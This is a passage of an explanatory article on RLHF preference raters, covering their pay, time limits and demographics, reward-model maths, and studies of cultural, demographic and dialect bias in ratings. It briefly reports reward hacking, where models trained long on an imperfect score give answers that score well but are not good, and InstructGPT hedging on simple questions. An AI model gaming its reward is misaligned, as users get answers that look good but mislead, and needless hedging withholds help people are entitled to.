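# Cultural and linguistic bias among preference raters, and when formatting and tone outweigh factual accuracy

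## What do preference raters do, and who are they?

Preference raters compare two answers from AI chat models to the same prompt and choose the better one. AI developers use these choices to train their models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and public ranking sites use such choices to rank models. Some raters are contractors paid by the hour, some are crowdworkers, some are doctors or lawyers, and some are unpaid members of the public. Raters' culture and language may bias their choices, and they may give more weight to an answer's formatting, length and tone than to whether it is true.

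### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether it is fine to thaw a chicken on the kitchen counter, and the model produces two answers. Answer A, in two plain sentences, says no because bacteria multiply on the warm outside while the middle is still frozen, and recommends the fridge. Answer B opens with a friendly line, arranges its advice under bold headings and says the counter is fine for up to six hours. Standard food-safety advice agrees with A. In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads both answers and picks one or declares a tie.

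One choice teaches a model very little, so developers collect many thousands and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, which is higher the more likely raters are to prefer that answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for turning wins and losses into scores, connects the numbers to the choices. If *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers, then

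P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. If B scores 1.2 and A scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice, which in this example is 0.37 if the rater picked B and 1.17 if the rater picked A.

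In the last step, the chat model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. No person reads these answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did all this for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The team dropped ties and trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the last step on 31,000 prompts. They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the chat model drifted too far from its starting point, because training for long enough on an imperfect score produces answers that score well but aren't good.

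### What guidelines ask for, and what the clock allows

Guidelines do ask raters to care about truth, but those for InstructGPT ranked it differently in training and in the final evaluation. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness on most tasks. They allowed an exception when one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not on a subject like medicine or law. When these aims conflicted in the training data, the team put helpfulness first. The team also asked raters to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged on simple questions.

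More recent guidelines are mostly secret, but some have leaked. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, Cox (2026) described an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. Under one guide, help should be accurate and its style "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tone is part of what these raters grade, so a rater who prefers the warmer of two answers may be following instructions. The project also trains ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, so not all the instructions encourage charm. People from different places could reasonably disagree about how much warmth is appropriate.

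Raters may not have time to check whether an answer is accurate. The fullest account of their working conditions in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), a local of the Communications Workers of America, released that September with the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of that group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker, who checks facts all day, gets five minutes per task. Another recalled having five minutes to read, grade and comment on essay-length answers. A third said that the vendor does not pay for minutes over the limit. A rater can check the chicken claim with one search, but checking a dozen claims in an essay would take several times the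 five minutes allowed.

Raters also get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, and only 13% of respondents said this never happens. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers when they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knows no pharmacology would then be judging mostly the clarity, layout and tone of an answer about drug interactions.

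These percentages can't be generalized to all raters because the union and TechEquity campaign on the issue, recruited through social media and worker networks, and included content moderators and people who grade search results among their respondents. But workers at several vendors complained about time limits, which makes those complaints harder to attribute to one bad employer.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an internal document that bars contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects from using any AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. OpenAI wants human judgement rather than a chatbot's, but the rule leaves reviewers with less help on text in a second language they know poorly. In 2022, some InstructGPT raters had used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Cox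 also spoke to one anonymous contractor who had worked for various AI companies and admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. It is not known how many others do this.

### Who the raters are

The best-known description of a rater pool is now dated. It covers the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test that covered sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. In a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The percentages differ in steps of about five points, which is consistent with 18 or 19 respondents, so 22% probably means four people. More than 96% of the data was in English.

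Two raters in this pool agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a single rater to save money. Roughly a quarter of the choices might therefore have gone the other way with a different rater. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the model merely suited the people who trained it by hiring a second set of raters, who preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first set. This result is only partly reassuring, because the second set came from the same vendors.

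The make-up of a pool can change quickly. Two years earlier, OpenAI had surveyed 21 raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and they were more likely to be White and American than the later group. Neither group resembled the world's chatbot users.

Paid contractors now work on a far larger scale, with more than ten thousand on OpenAI projects, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. In the union survey, the median wage was $15 an hour and the median time with the current employer was one year. Of the respondents who gave their ethnicity, 80% were White, and of those who gave their gender, 52% were women. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelance journalist in California who rates real, anonymised chats against a list of criteria for the platform Outlier. The work is mostly in half-hour blocks and mostly pays $17 to $20 an hour.

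Crowdworkers choose small tasks from a public listing on sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Academic researchers often recruit there because they can reach hundreds of people in a day and select them by country or age group. But Prolific participants usually get a page of instructions and no long training, so results from them may not hold for contractors who have spent months working from a developer's rulebook.

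In 2026, reporters wrote more about credentialed experts than about any other part of the market. According to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, data platforms have moved from generalist work towards tasks that need field experience or a postgraduate degree, and one OpenAI project employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 an hour or more for coders, lawyers and bankers. Advertised pay varies widely, and on December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed one platform offering $24 an hour in law, medicine and finance and another offering $300. Experts who are hired may not be given work that uses their expertise. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor had wanted specialists in areas of biology, then gave them the same tasks as everyone else.

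Arena voters are visitors to a public site where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. They know what they wanted because they wrote the prompt themselves, whereas a contractor has to guess what a stranger meant. But they have no training, guidelines or reviewer. Arena operators can adjust a ranking statistically for length and formatting, which is called style control, but this doesn't correct for which people happened to visit and vote.

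### Where human preference still enters training

Some kinds of training now rely less on raters' choices. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a worry that spread through the industry more than a year earlier that chatbots trained on ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still not reliable enough to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and test whether it works, which provides a reward without a rater. The same is true of mathematics problems with checkable answers.

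Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies have been paying professionals to write one. Katya, a content marketer who lost work to AI and took a job through the data company Mercor, wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes that answer ideal. Each task took hours. An AI judge can then apply the list to any number of answers. AI judges can also compare answers in place of people. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model used written principles to pick the less harmful of two answers, while people still judged helpfulness. Both methods still depend on human preferences, but the views of the few people who wrote the list or the principles are applied to every answer.

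*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind. Direct preference optimisation, a related method that is increasingly popular, skips the separate reward model but still learns from people's comparisons. Anthropic has confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. In interviews with the Australian research centre ADM+S, data workers reported getting less work over time, and harder tasks.

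Much of the rating work still left to people concerns the chatbot's manner. 凤凰网 reports that in her next project Katya, a copywriter, graded real conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone suited the users. Many of them seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

### What companies do not disclose

OpenAI appears to have published no survey comparable to the 2022 one for the raters behind its current models. Outsiders do not know which countries and languages the leading developers' raters come from, how many people judge each comparison, what happens when they disagree, or how much of the training signal now comes from AI judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper about whose culture and values the method transmits, already had to rely on the InstructGPT details. Coyne reviewed landmark papers in the field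 and found that developers often explain their choice of raters and instructions only partially, implicitly or not at all.

The raters are hardly better informed. Katya's managers referred to the company she was working for only as "the client". Workers in the Australian interviews often could not tell whose model they were labelling for, or whether a person or an AI was checking their work. Researchers outside the companies therefore study crowdworkers, public datasets and arena votes instead.

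### Two claims that need separate tests

Suppose two raters both choose Answer B, which is wrong about thawing chicken. One grew up in a family that always thawed meat on the counter. The other has no opinion about how to thaw chicken but found the bold headings convincing. The reward model receives the same data from both, and B's score goes up.

The first rater illustrates the claim that groups of raters differ. To test it, a researcher shows the same pairs to people of different backgrounds and compares their choices. The second rater illustrates the claim that raters in general favour presentation. To test that, a researcher keeps the content the same, changes the layout or tone, and checks whether the choices change. Either claim could be true without the other. If bold headings sway everyone equally, the groups will look identical, but the ranking will still be wrong. Raters can also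 disagree when layout plays no part. If half of them always choose A and the other half always choose B, the Bradley–Terry gap is zero, as it would be if no rater had a preference.

The remedies also differ. Recruiting fixed numbers from each group (a stratified sample) can correct an unbalanced panel, but not a habit that every group shares. Coyne distinguishes raters who supply evidence about a fact from raters who have a say because they represent the public. Raters supply evidence about whether the chicken is safe, and those who chose B made a mistake. There may be no wrong answer about how friendly the response should be, and what matters then is whose preferences the panel includes.

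## Do raters from different backgrounds prefer different answers?

Raters from different backgrounds prefer different answers on average, but most of the gaps are modest, and people within the same group disagree a lot. A direct test would have everyone choose between the same pairs of answers, but the main studies don't quite do this. In some, participants have their own chatbot conversations, so people from different groups judge different answers. Others use a common pool of answers but ask for scores instead of choices, and people from different cultures may use a scale differently.

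### Age, politics and ethnicity in the US and the UK

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 AI models by 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Prolific sells access to people from chosen demographic groups, so it benefits if demographics turn out to matter. The authors have released the data, so others can check the result.

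The team recruited participants to fill quotas for 22 groups, each defined by a country and either an age band, an ethnic group or a political affiliation. Each participant picked a subject and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities, including reasoning and communication style.

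A young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of these groups, and any of them might explain her vote. To separate their effects, the team extended the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model gets a general skill score, plus a small adjustment for every age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. When a rater compares models A and B, A's advantage is

η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

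where the adjustments are the sum of the three that apply to that rater. The chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = exp(η) / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

and ν is a number that sets how common ties are. Suppose that A and B are equally skilled and that 10% of votes are ties. A rater whose groups lean neither way picks A 45% of the time. If the rater's adjustments favour A by 0.35 in total, the figure rises to 54%. Because the adjustments simply add up, this method can't detect a taste that appears only in a combination, such as one peculiar to older Conservatives.

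Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places when raters were grouped by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the older groups in both countries and first overall.

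Ranks exaggerate small differences because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a few extra votes could move one of them several places. But this also affects the results for politics and ethnicity, so it doesn't explain why the shift by age was about twice as large. A better explanation might be that people of different ages asked for different things. Participants chose their own subjects, from health to sport to cooking, and a model that is good at one may be mediocre at another. Age may also be a proxy for experience with chatbots. The analysis did not include education, income or gender.

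Participants aged 55 and over declared ties 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. Age made little difference to ties on communication style, but ties on reasoning and task performance rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest. Across all ages, participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. So in at least 55% of comparisons, participants picked an overall winner despite declaring a tie on trust, ethics and safety.

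### Raters from around the world

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, covered far more of the world with far fewer people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. About 300 lived in the US and 300 in the UK, in samples that roughly matched each country's census, and the other 900 or so came from other countries. Participants talked to 21 models that are now outdated.

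A participant typed an opening message, read up to four answers and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers told the models to keep each answer to 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the scores. They wanted disagreement, so they asked each participant for two conversations about something they valued, two about something controversial and two about anything.

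Model rankings varied a lot between regions. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. It is hard to say how much of this is due to culture. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the noise was large enough to leave little separation between the top ten models, and some regional groups can't have been much larger than that.

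What people asked about also varied by region and age. Americans asked about abortion more often than people anywhere else, and older people asked more about elections and travel. The choice of subject affects how models rank. A model called Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and worse in open conversation, while Claude 2 did the opposite. A region's ranking therefore reflects both the answers its people prefer and the questions they ask. To separate the two, the researchers looked for near-identical questions from different people. One cluster of questions, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Scores still differed from person to person, but such clusters are too small to show which differences come from culture.

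Participants from different places largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important. In a survey before the conversations, they rated the importance of each at between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. The importance of a model's alignment with their values averaged 54, and the answers ranged widely. These ratings don't show whether participants could recognise an accurate answer.

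In the US sample, participants picked the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Their tastes overlapped a good deal, but they still preferred another model more than half the time. The researchers also simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everyone. Panels of men chose models that suited the US population less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of White participants did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't White.

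### Scores for answers from a common pool

Before 2025, researchers studying rater backgrounds mostly asked people to label individual texts or conversations rather than choose the better of two chatbot answers. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the best-known datasets. In the version of DICES it uses, 104 people judged the safety of 350 conversations with AI, and nearly all of them judged every conversation. For POPQUORN, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails. Work of this kind found that raters' backgrounds were associated with their labels.

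Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to chatbot training in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers from a pool of 1,761, all to prompts about gender. A small chatbot without safety training wrote the answers, in some cases after the researchers had told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Germans read a translation. Each participant read five answers and said how far they agreed that each one was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

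Ali and colleagues report the gaps as percentages that are easy to misread. For example, they write that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, and the difference in the share of people who call an answer toxic is smaller. If 40% of women call an answer toxic, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.82 gives odds of 0.55 for men, which corresponds to about 35% of them. The table shows all seven clear differences converted this way.

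| Group, and comparison group | Quality | Odds ratio | If 40% of the comparison group agree, the group's figure is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black, compared with White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
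| Black, compared with White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers ran 70 such tests, and chance would produce about one result as strong as the weakest of these seven. The age result is odd because people over 60 did not differ clearly from the youngest group. Only 94 participants were aged 51 to 60 and 46 were older, so the result is weak evidence of a trend. The gap between men and women may also be larger here than for ordinary questions, since every prompt was about gender and many of the answers were offensive.

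Germans and Americans did not differ clearly on any of the five qualities. The researchers had expected culture to matter. This result is evidence against a large effect, but comparing two rich Western countries is a weak test. The Community Alignment survey covered five countries.

### Models tuned on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a trained model. They used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune separate copies of seven open models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

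Copies tuned on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than copies tuned on men's. Copies tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than copies tuned on conservatives', and the gap between copies tuned on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, made no clear difference to emotional awareness.

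Black and conservative participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. One possible explanation is that more approving raters accept answers that stricter raters would reject, so training rewards those answers.

The AI judge may also favor one group's views. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open models to judge the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness of texts that people had already rated. With no instructions about whose view to take, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. GPT-4o-mini was not among the models tested, but if it has the same bias, it would score models tuned on White participants' ratings too highly. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, which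 suggests it is generally accurate but doesn't rule out a bias towards one group.

The composition of a panel can change a model's behaviour, by a few percentage points in this experiment. The method for handling disagreement made a bigger difference. About three people rated each answer on average, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic they were than the untuned models.

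| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. The first conclusion is well supported. Part of the advantage may come from having more training examples, and the version that required full agreement had to discard most of the answers. But averaging, which also leaves one label per answer, worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. If two people find an answer harmless and one finds it very toxic, the average still reflects the third person's rating, which a majority vote would discard.

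The second conclusion needs more evidence. Most groups want less toxic answers, and a model can become less toxic without better reflecting any minority's views. To show that minorities benefit, the researchers would have to ask people from those groups to judge the finished models.

### How much does background explain?

People in the same group often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. If gender or politics explained most of the disagreement, these figures would be much closer to 1.

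Orlikowski and colleagues tested the question more directly by training an AI model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. They combined five datasets, including DICES and POPQUORN, with about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people in the US. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

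For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number made no real difference. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The small improvement for familiar raters was misleading because it came mainly from people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared. If only one person is an Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model can draw on her ratings of other texts. For people with common profiles, demographics gave no consistent improvement.

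This result and the group differences in Ali and colleagues' study can both be true, though they seem to conflict. For the answer that 40% of women and 35% of men call toxic, the best guess for any one rater, woman or man, is that they won't call it toxic. Knowing a rater's gender therefore doesn't change the prediction, even though gender is related to the ratings.

A difference of this size can still matter because training pools thousands of choices. If 60% of one group prefer an answer to its rival, the Bradley–Terry gap between the two answers is 0.41. If 65% of another group prefer it, the gap is 0.62. A developer that recruits only from the second group will train its model to favour that answer more strongly, even though nobody could guess an individual's choice from their group.

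Orlikowski and colleagues' result has limits. Most of the texts were tweets, emails and comments, none of the tasks asked for a choice between two answers, and people from different countries might have been easier to tell apart. They also point out that Fleisig and others found the opposite in 2023, when demographics helped more than identification numbers. But Occhipinti and colleagues, reviewing later work, agree that a rater's past ratings or stated values predict judgements better than demographic labels do.

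*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, found even smaller group differences. The researchers wrote 2,262 short dilemmas of the kind people bring to chatbots. In one, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit it to an equally frightened team. Ten people from a pool of 550 judged each dilemma, and each picked the better of two courses of action or said they were about the same. One action always showed more empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or emotional control than the other.

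Americans and English people both chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time and the more assertive one 49% of the time. Their largest gap was four points, on controlling emotions. Men and women differed by at most two points on every trait. Age made slightly more difference. People under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for older groups.

These percentages are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so they can hide differences that cancel out. For example, the totals could match if Americans favoured empathy at work and the English favoured it at home. Most participants also came from only two English-speaking countries. Still, when choosing directly between two options, the groups gave very similar answers overall.

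### When a gap in scores isn't a gap in preference

Two people might score the answers about thawing chicken on a 100-point slider. One gives the correct answer 90 and the wrong one 50, while the other gives them 70 and 60. Both prefer the correct answer, and they may prefer it equally strongly, with the first rater just using more of the scale. A researcher who averages scores by country might mistake this difference in scale use for a stronger preference for the correct answer in the first rater's country.

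Survey researchers call such habits response styles. The two they study most are acquiescence, a readiness to agree with a statement whatever it says, and extreme responding, a readiness to use the ends of the scale. A simple way to write them down is

score = *a* + *b* × liking

where *a* is higher for people who agree readily and *b* is larger for people who use the ends of the scale. When the same person scores two answers and the researcher subtracts one score from the other, *a* disappears. What remains is *b* times the difference in liking. Since *b* is positive, it can stretch or shrink the gap but can't reverse it. A choice between two answers therefore depends only on which one the rater likes more.

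Both habits vary between cultures. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and treats them as a substantial threat to cross-cultural surveys. According to *Clusters of cultures*, people in Spain, Italy and Greece agree more readily than people in Germany, France and England. The habits also vary within a country. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) found that a general style of giving more extreme answers and fewer midpoint answers was weaker among men and among people with more education.

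Researchers disagree about which cultures favour extreme answers, so there is no simple correction by country. In the 33-nation study, extreme responding was most common in cultures that value self-reliance. But *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites Lamm and Keller, who found more of it among people from collectivist backgrounds. The language of the questionnaire also matters. In a 26-country study from 2006, Harzing found that people gave more middling and fewer extreme answers in English than in their native language. PRISM's participants all wrote in English, a second language for many of them.

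Response styles could in principle explain some of Ali and colleagues' results. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a review of health surveys, reports that African Americans tend to use the ends of five-point agreement scales more than White Americans do, while Asian Americans tend to use the middle. The largest ethnic gap in Ali and colleagues' data was between Black and White participants.

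A general tendency to agree is unlikely to explain the gap between Black and White participants, because it would raise ratings for toxicity as well as emotional awareness. Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants for emotional awareness and sensitivity, but almost identical ratings for toxicity and stereotyping. Men's lower ratings for toxicity and stereotyping also don't look like a general reluctance to agree, since their other three ratings were as high as women's. Extreme responding is harder to rule out. For this analysis the researchers merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", which removes much of its effect, but a group that avoids the neutral option could still look different.

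Equal average scores can also hide differences between groups. Occhipinti and colleagues give an example from POPQUORN, a sarcastic Reddit comment about politicians and women's bodies. Four men all rated its offensiveness near the middle of the scale. Of the four women, two found it not offensive at all, one found it very offensive and one chose the midpoint. The men's and women's averages were identical. Four people per group is far too few to support conclusions about men and women in general.

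How far response styles matter therefore depends on the rating format.

| Format | Where researchers used it | Does readiness to agree affect it? | Does use of the ends affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree–disagree scale | Ali and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Scale from "not at all" to "very" | POPQUORN | Less, as there is no statement to agree with | Yes |
| Slider for each answer | Kirk and colleagues | Less, for the same reason | Yes |
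| Pairwise comparison | Petrova and colleagues | No | No, but groups may differ in how readily they declare a tie |

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are hard to compare between people. For their regional rankings, they turned the scores into wins and losses, counting two answers as tied if a participant scored them within five points of each other. This removes most of the problem, but a participant who uses a narrow part of the slider still produces more ties and so has less influence on the ranking.

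This objection applies less to HUMAINE's shifts by age, because its participants chose between two models. The higher rate of ties among older people is harder to interpret. They may have seen less difference between the models or been more willing to say they saw none.

Researchers who need scores can adjust them for differences in how people use the scale. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) describes a standard method. The researchers calculated the average of each participant's 36 ratings and the share that fell at either end of the scale, then compared these figures between groups. They also repeated the main analysis after subtracting each participant's average from every rating and dividing by how widely that participant's ratings varied. This adjustment also removes real differences in preference. If people in one country liked every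 piece of music more, the adjusted scores wouldn't show it. The method also needs many ratings from each person, and Ali and colleagues' participants judged only five answers each.

*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) warns that differences in how people use rating scales also enter the human feedback that developers collect for training. Pairwise comparisons avoid most of this problem, but they discard information about how strongly a rater feels. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than the same ratings converted to agree or disagree. A developer that wants to measure strength of feeling across countries must first check whether a 5 means the same thing in each.

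## How do raters' languages and dialects affect their choices?

A rater's language can affect the training data in three ways. A developer may accept only raters with a certain command of the language. Those raters may favour wording that sounds correct or educated to them. A developer may also collect choices in English, translate the answers into Korean, and assume that Korean speakers would have made the same choices. There is fairly good evidence that reward models handle one dialect of English worse than standard English. The evidence that raters are the cause is much weaker, and the popular claim that African raters taught chatbots to write "delve" is unproven.

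### Who gets to rate

Recruiters ask about language skills before a rater sees any answers. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes hundreds, sometimes thousands, of LinkedIn postings in South Africa for "AI tutors" and similar jobs. Mindrift, a platform that advertises such work, normally asks applicants for a CV and a statement of language proficiency, according to the reporters Arends and Cleary. Several of its listings are for English editors and proofreaders, who may care more about grammar and word choice than most chatbot users do.

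Researchers who study other languages usually want native speakers. For *MENLO*, a dataset covering 47 language varieties, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) recruited native speakers from the region where each variety is spoken, so that Brazilians would not judge European Portuguese. Such people are expensive to find. *mR3* (2025), a project on AI judges for many languages, relied on 20 native speakers of 12 languages to check its materials, and seven of those languages, including Telugu, had only one speaker each. We can't tell from one person whether their preferences are typical of Telugu speakers.

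A native-speaker rule makes sense if the aim is to judge whether an answer sounds natural. But many users of English-language chatbots aren't native speakers, like the apparent learners whose conversations Katya graded. These users might want shorter sentences and more common words than a professional editor would choose.

### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They started from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. People chose the better answer for some prompts. For others, the benchmark's makers paired answers from a strong and a weaker AI model and assumed that the strong model's answer was better. After the researchers removed the programming questions, 1,843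 items remained, nearly all in standard American English.

Software then rewrote every prompt and answer. It applied ten grammatical rules, which turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" It also applied ten spelling rules, which changed words to match their pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked both sets of rules in earlier work. They found each grammatical rule acceptable at least 91% of the time. They gave the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

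When text is rewritten from standard English into a dialect without changing its meaning, the better answer should still get the higher score. All 17 reward models gave it the higher score less often after the rewriting. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In standard English, one model scored a refusal to reveal a partner's PIN above the answer "1234". In the dialect version, it scored "1234" higher, which is a mistake whatever dialect the user prefers to read.

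The rewritten answers also generally scored lower, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. But this result did not hold when people had written both versions. Mire and colleagues assembled 2,365 such pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language with standard-English translations. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

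Mire and colleagues attribute part of this discrepancy to the tweets, which don't look much like chatbot answers and came without prompts. The software's spellings could also be responsible. One rewritten answer contained "uploat" for "upload", and a reward model might give a low score to any text with odd spellings. Rewriting the same answers with equally odd spellings that belong to no dialect would help separate the two explanations.

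The team also tested whether reward models favour answers in the same dialect as the prompt. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models gave higher scores to standard-English answers than to answers in the dialect. This may not be a fault, because raters who speak the dialect might have chosen the standard answers too. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and others in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

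No raters took part in the study, so it provides less evidence about them than the title suggests. Some raters may have marked the dialect down. Mire and colleagues point to earlier work on hate speech, where raters' attitudes affected what they labelled as offensive. But raters may also have rarely seen the dialect. The team found little of it in the datasets that reward models learn from, so the models may have had too few examples. The bias could also come from the text that the underlying language models learned from before any rater was involved. It is hard to choose between these explanations because little is known about who rated most of these datasets.

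The experiment also assumes that the original choices still apply after the rewriting, since no speaker of the dialect compared the rewritten answers. A direct test of raters would show them the same answer in both dialects, with speakers and non-speakers in separate groups. Other varieties of English are worth testing too, because preference tuning seems to affect dialects around the world unequally.

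### Did African raters teach chatbots to write "delve"?

In biomedical abstracts, the use of "delves" rose from 0.21 times per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies ChatGPT as the likely source. When GPT-3.5 wrote about 10,000 abstracts for the study, it used the word 183 times per million.

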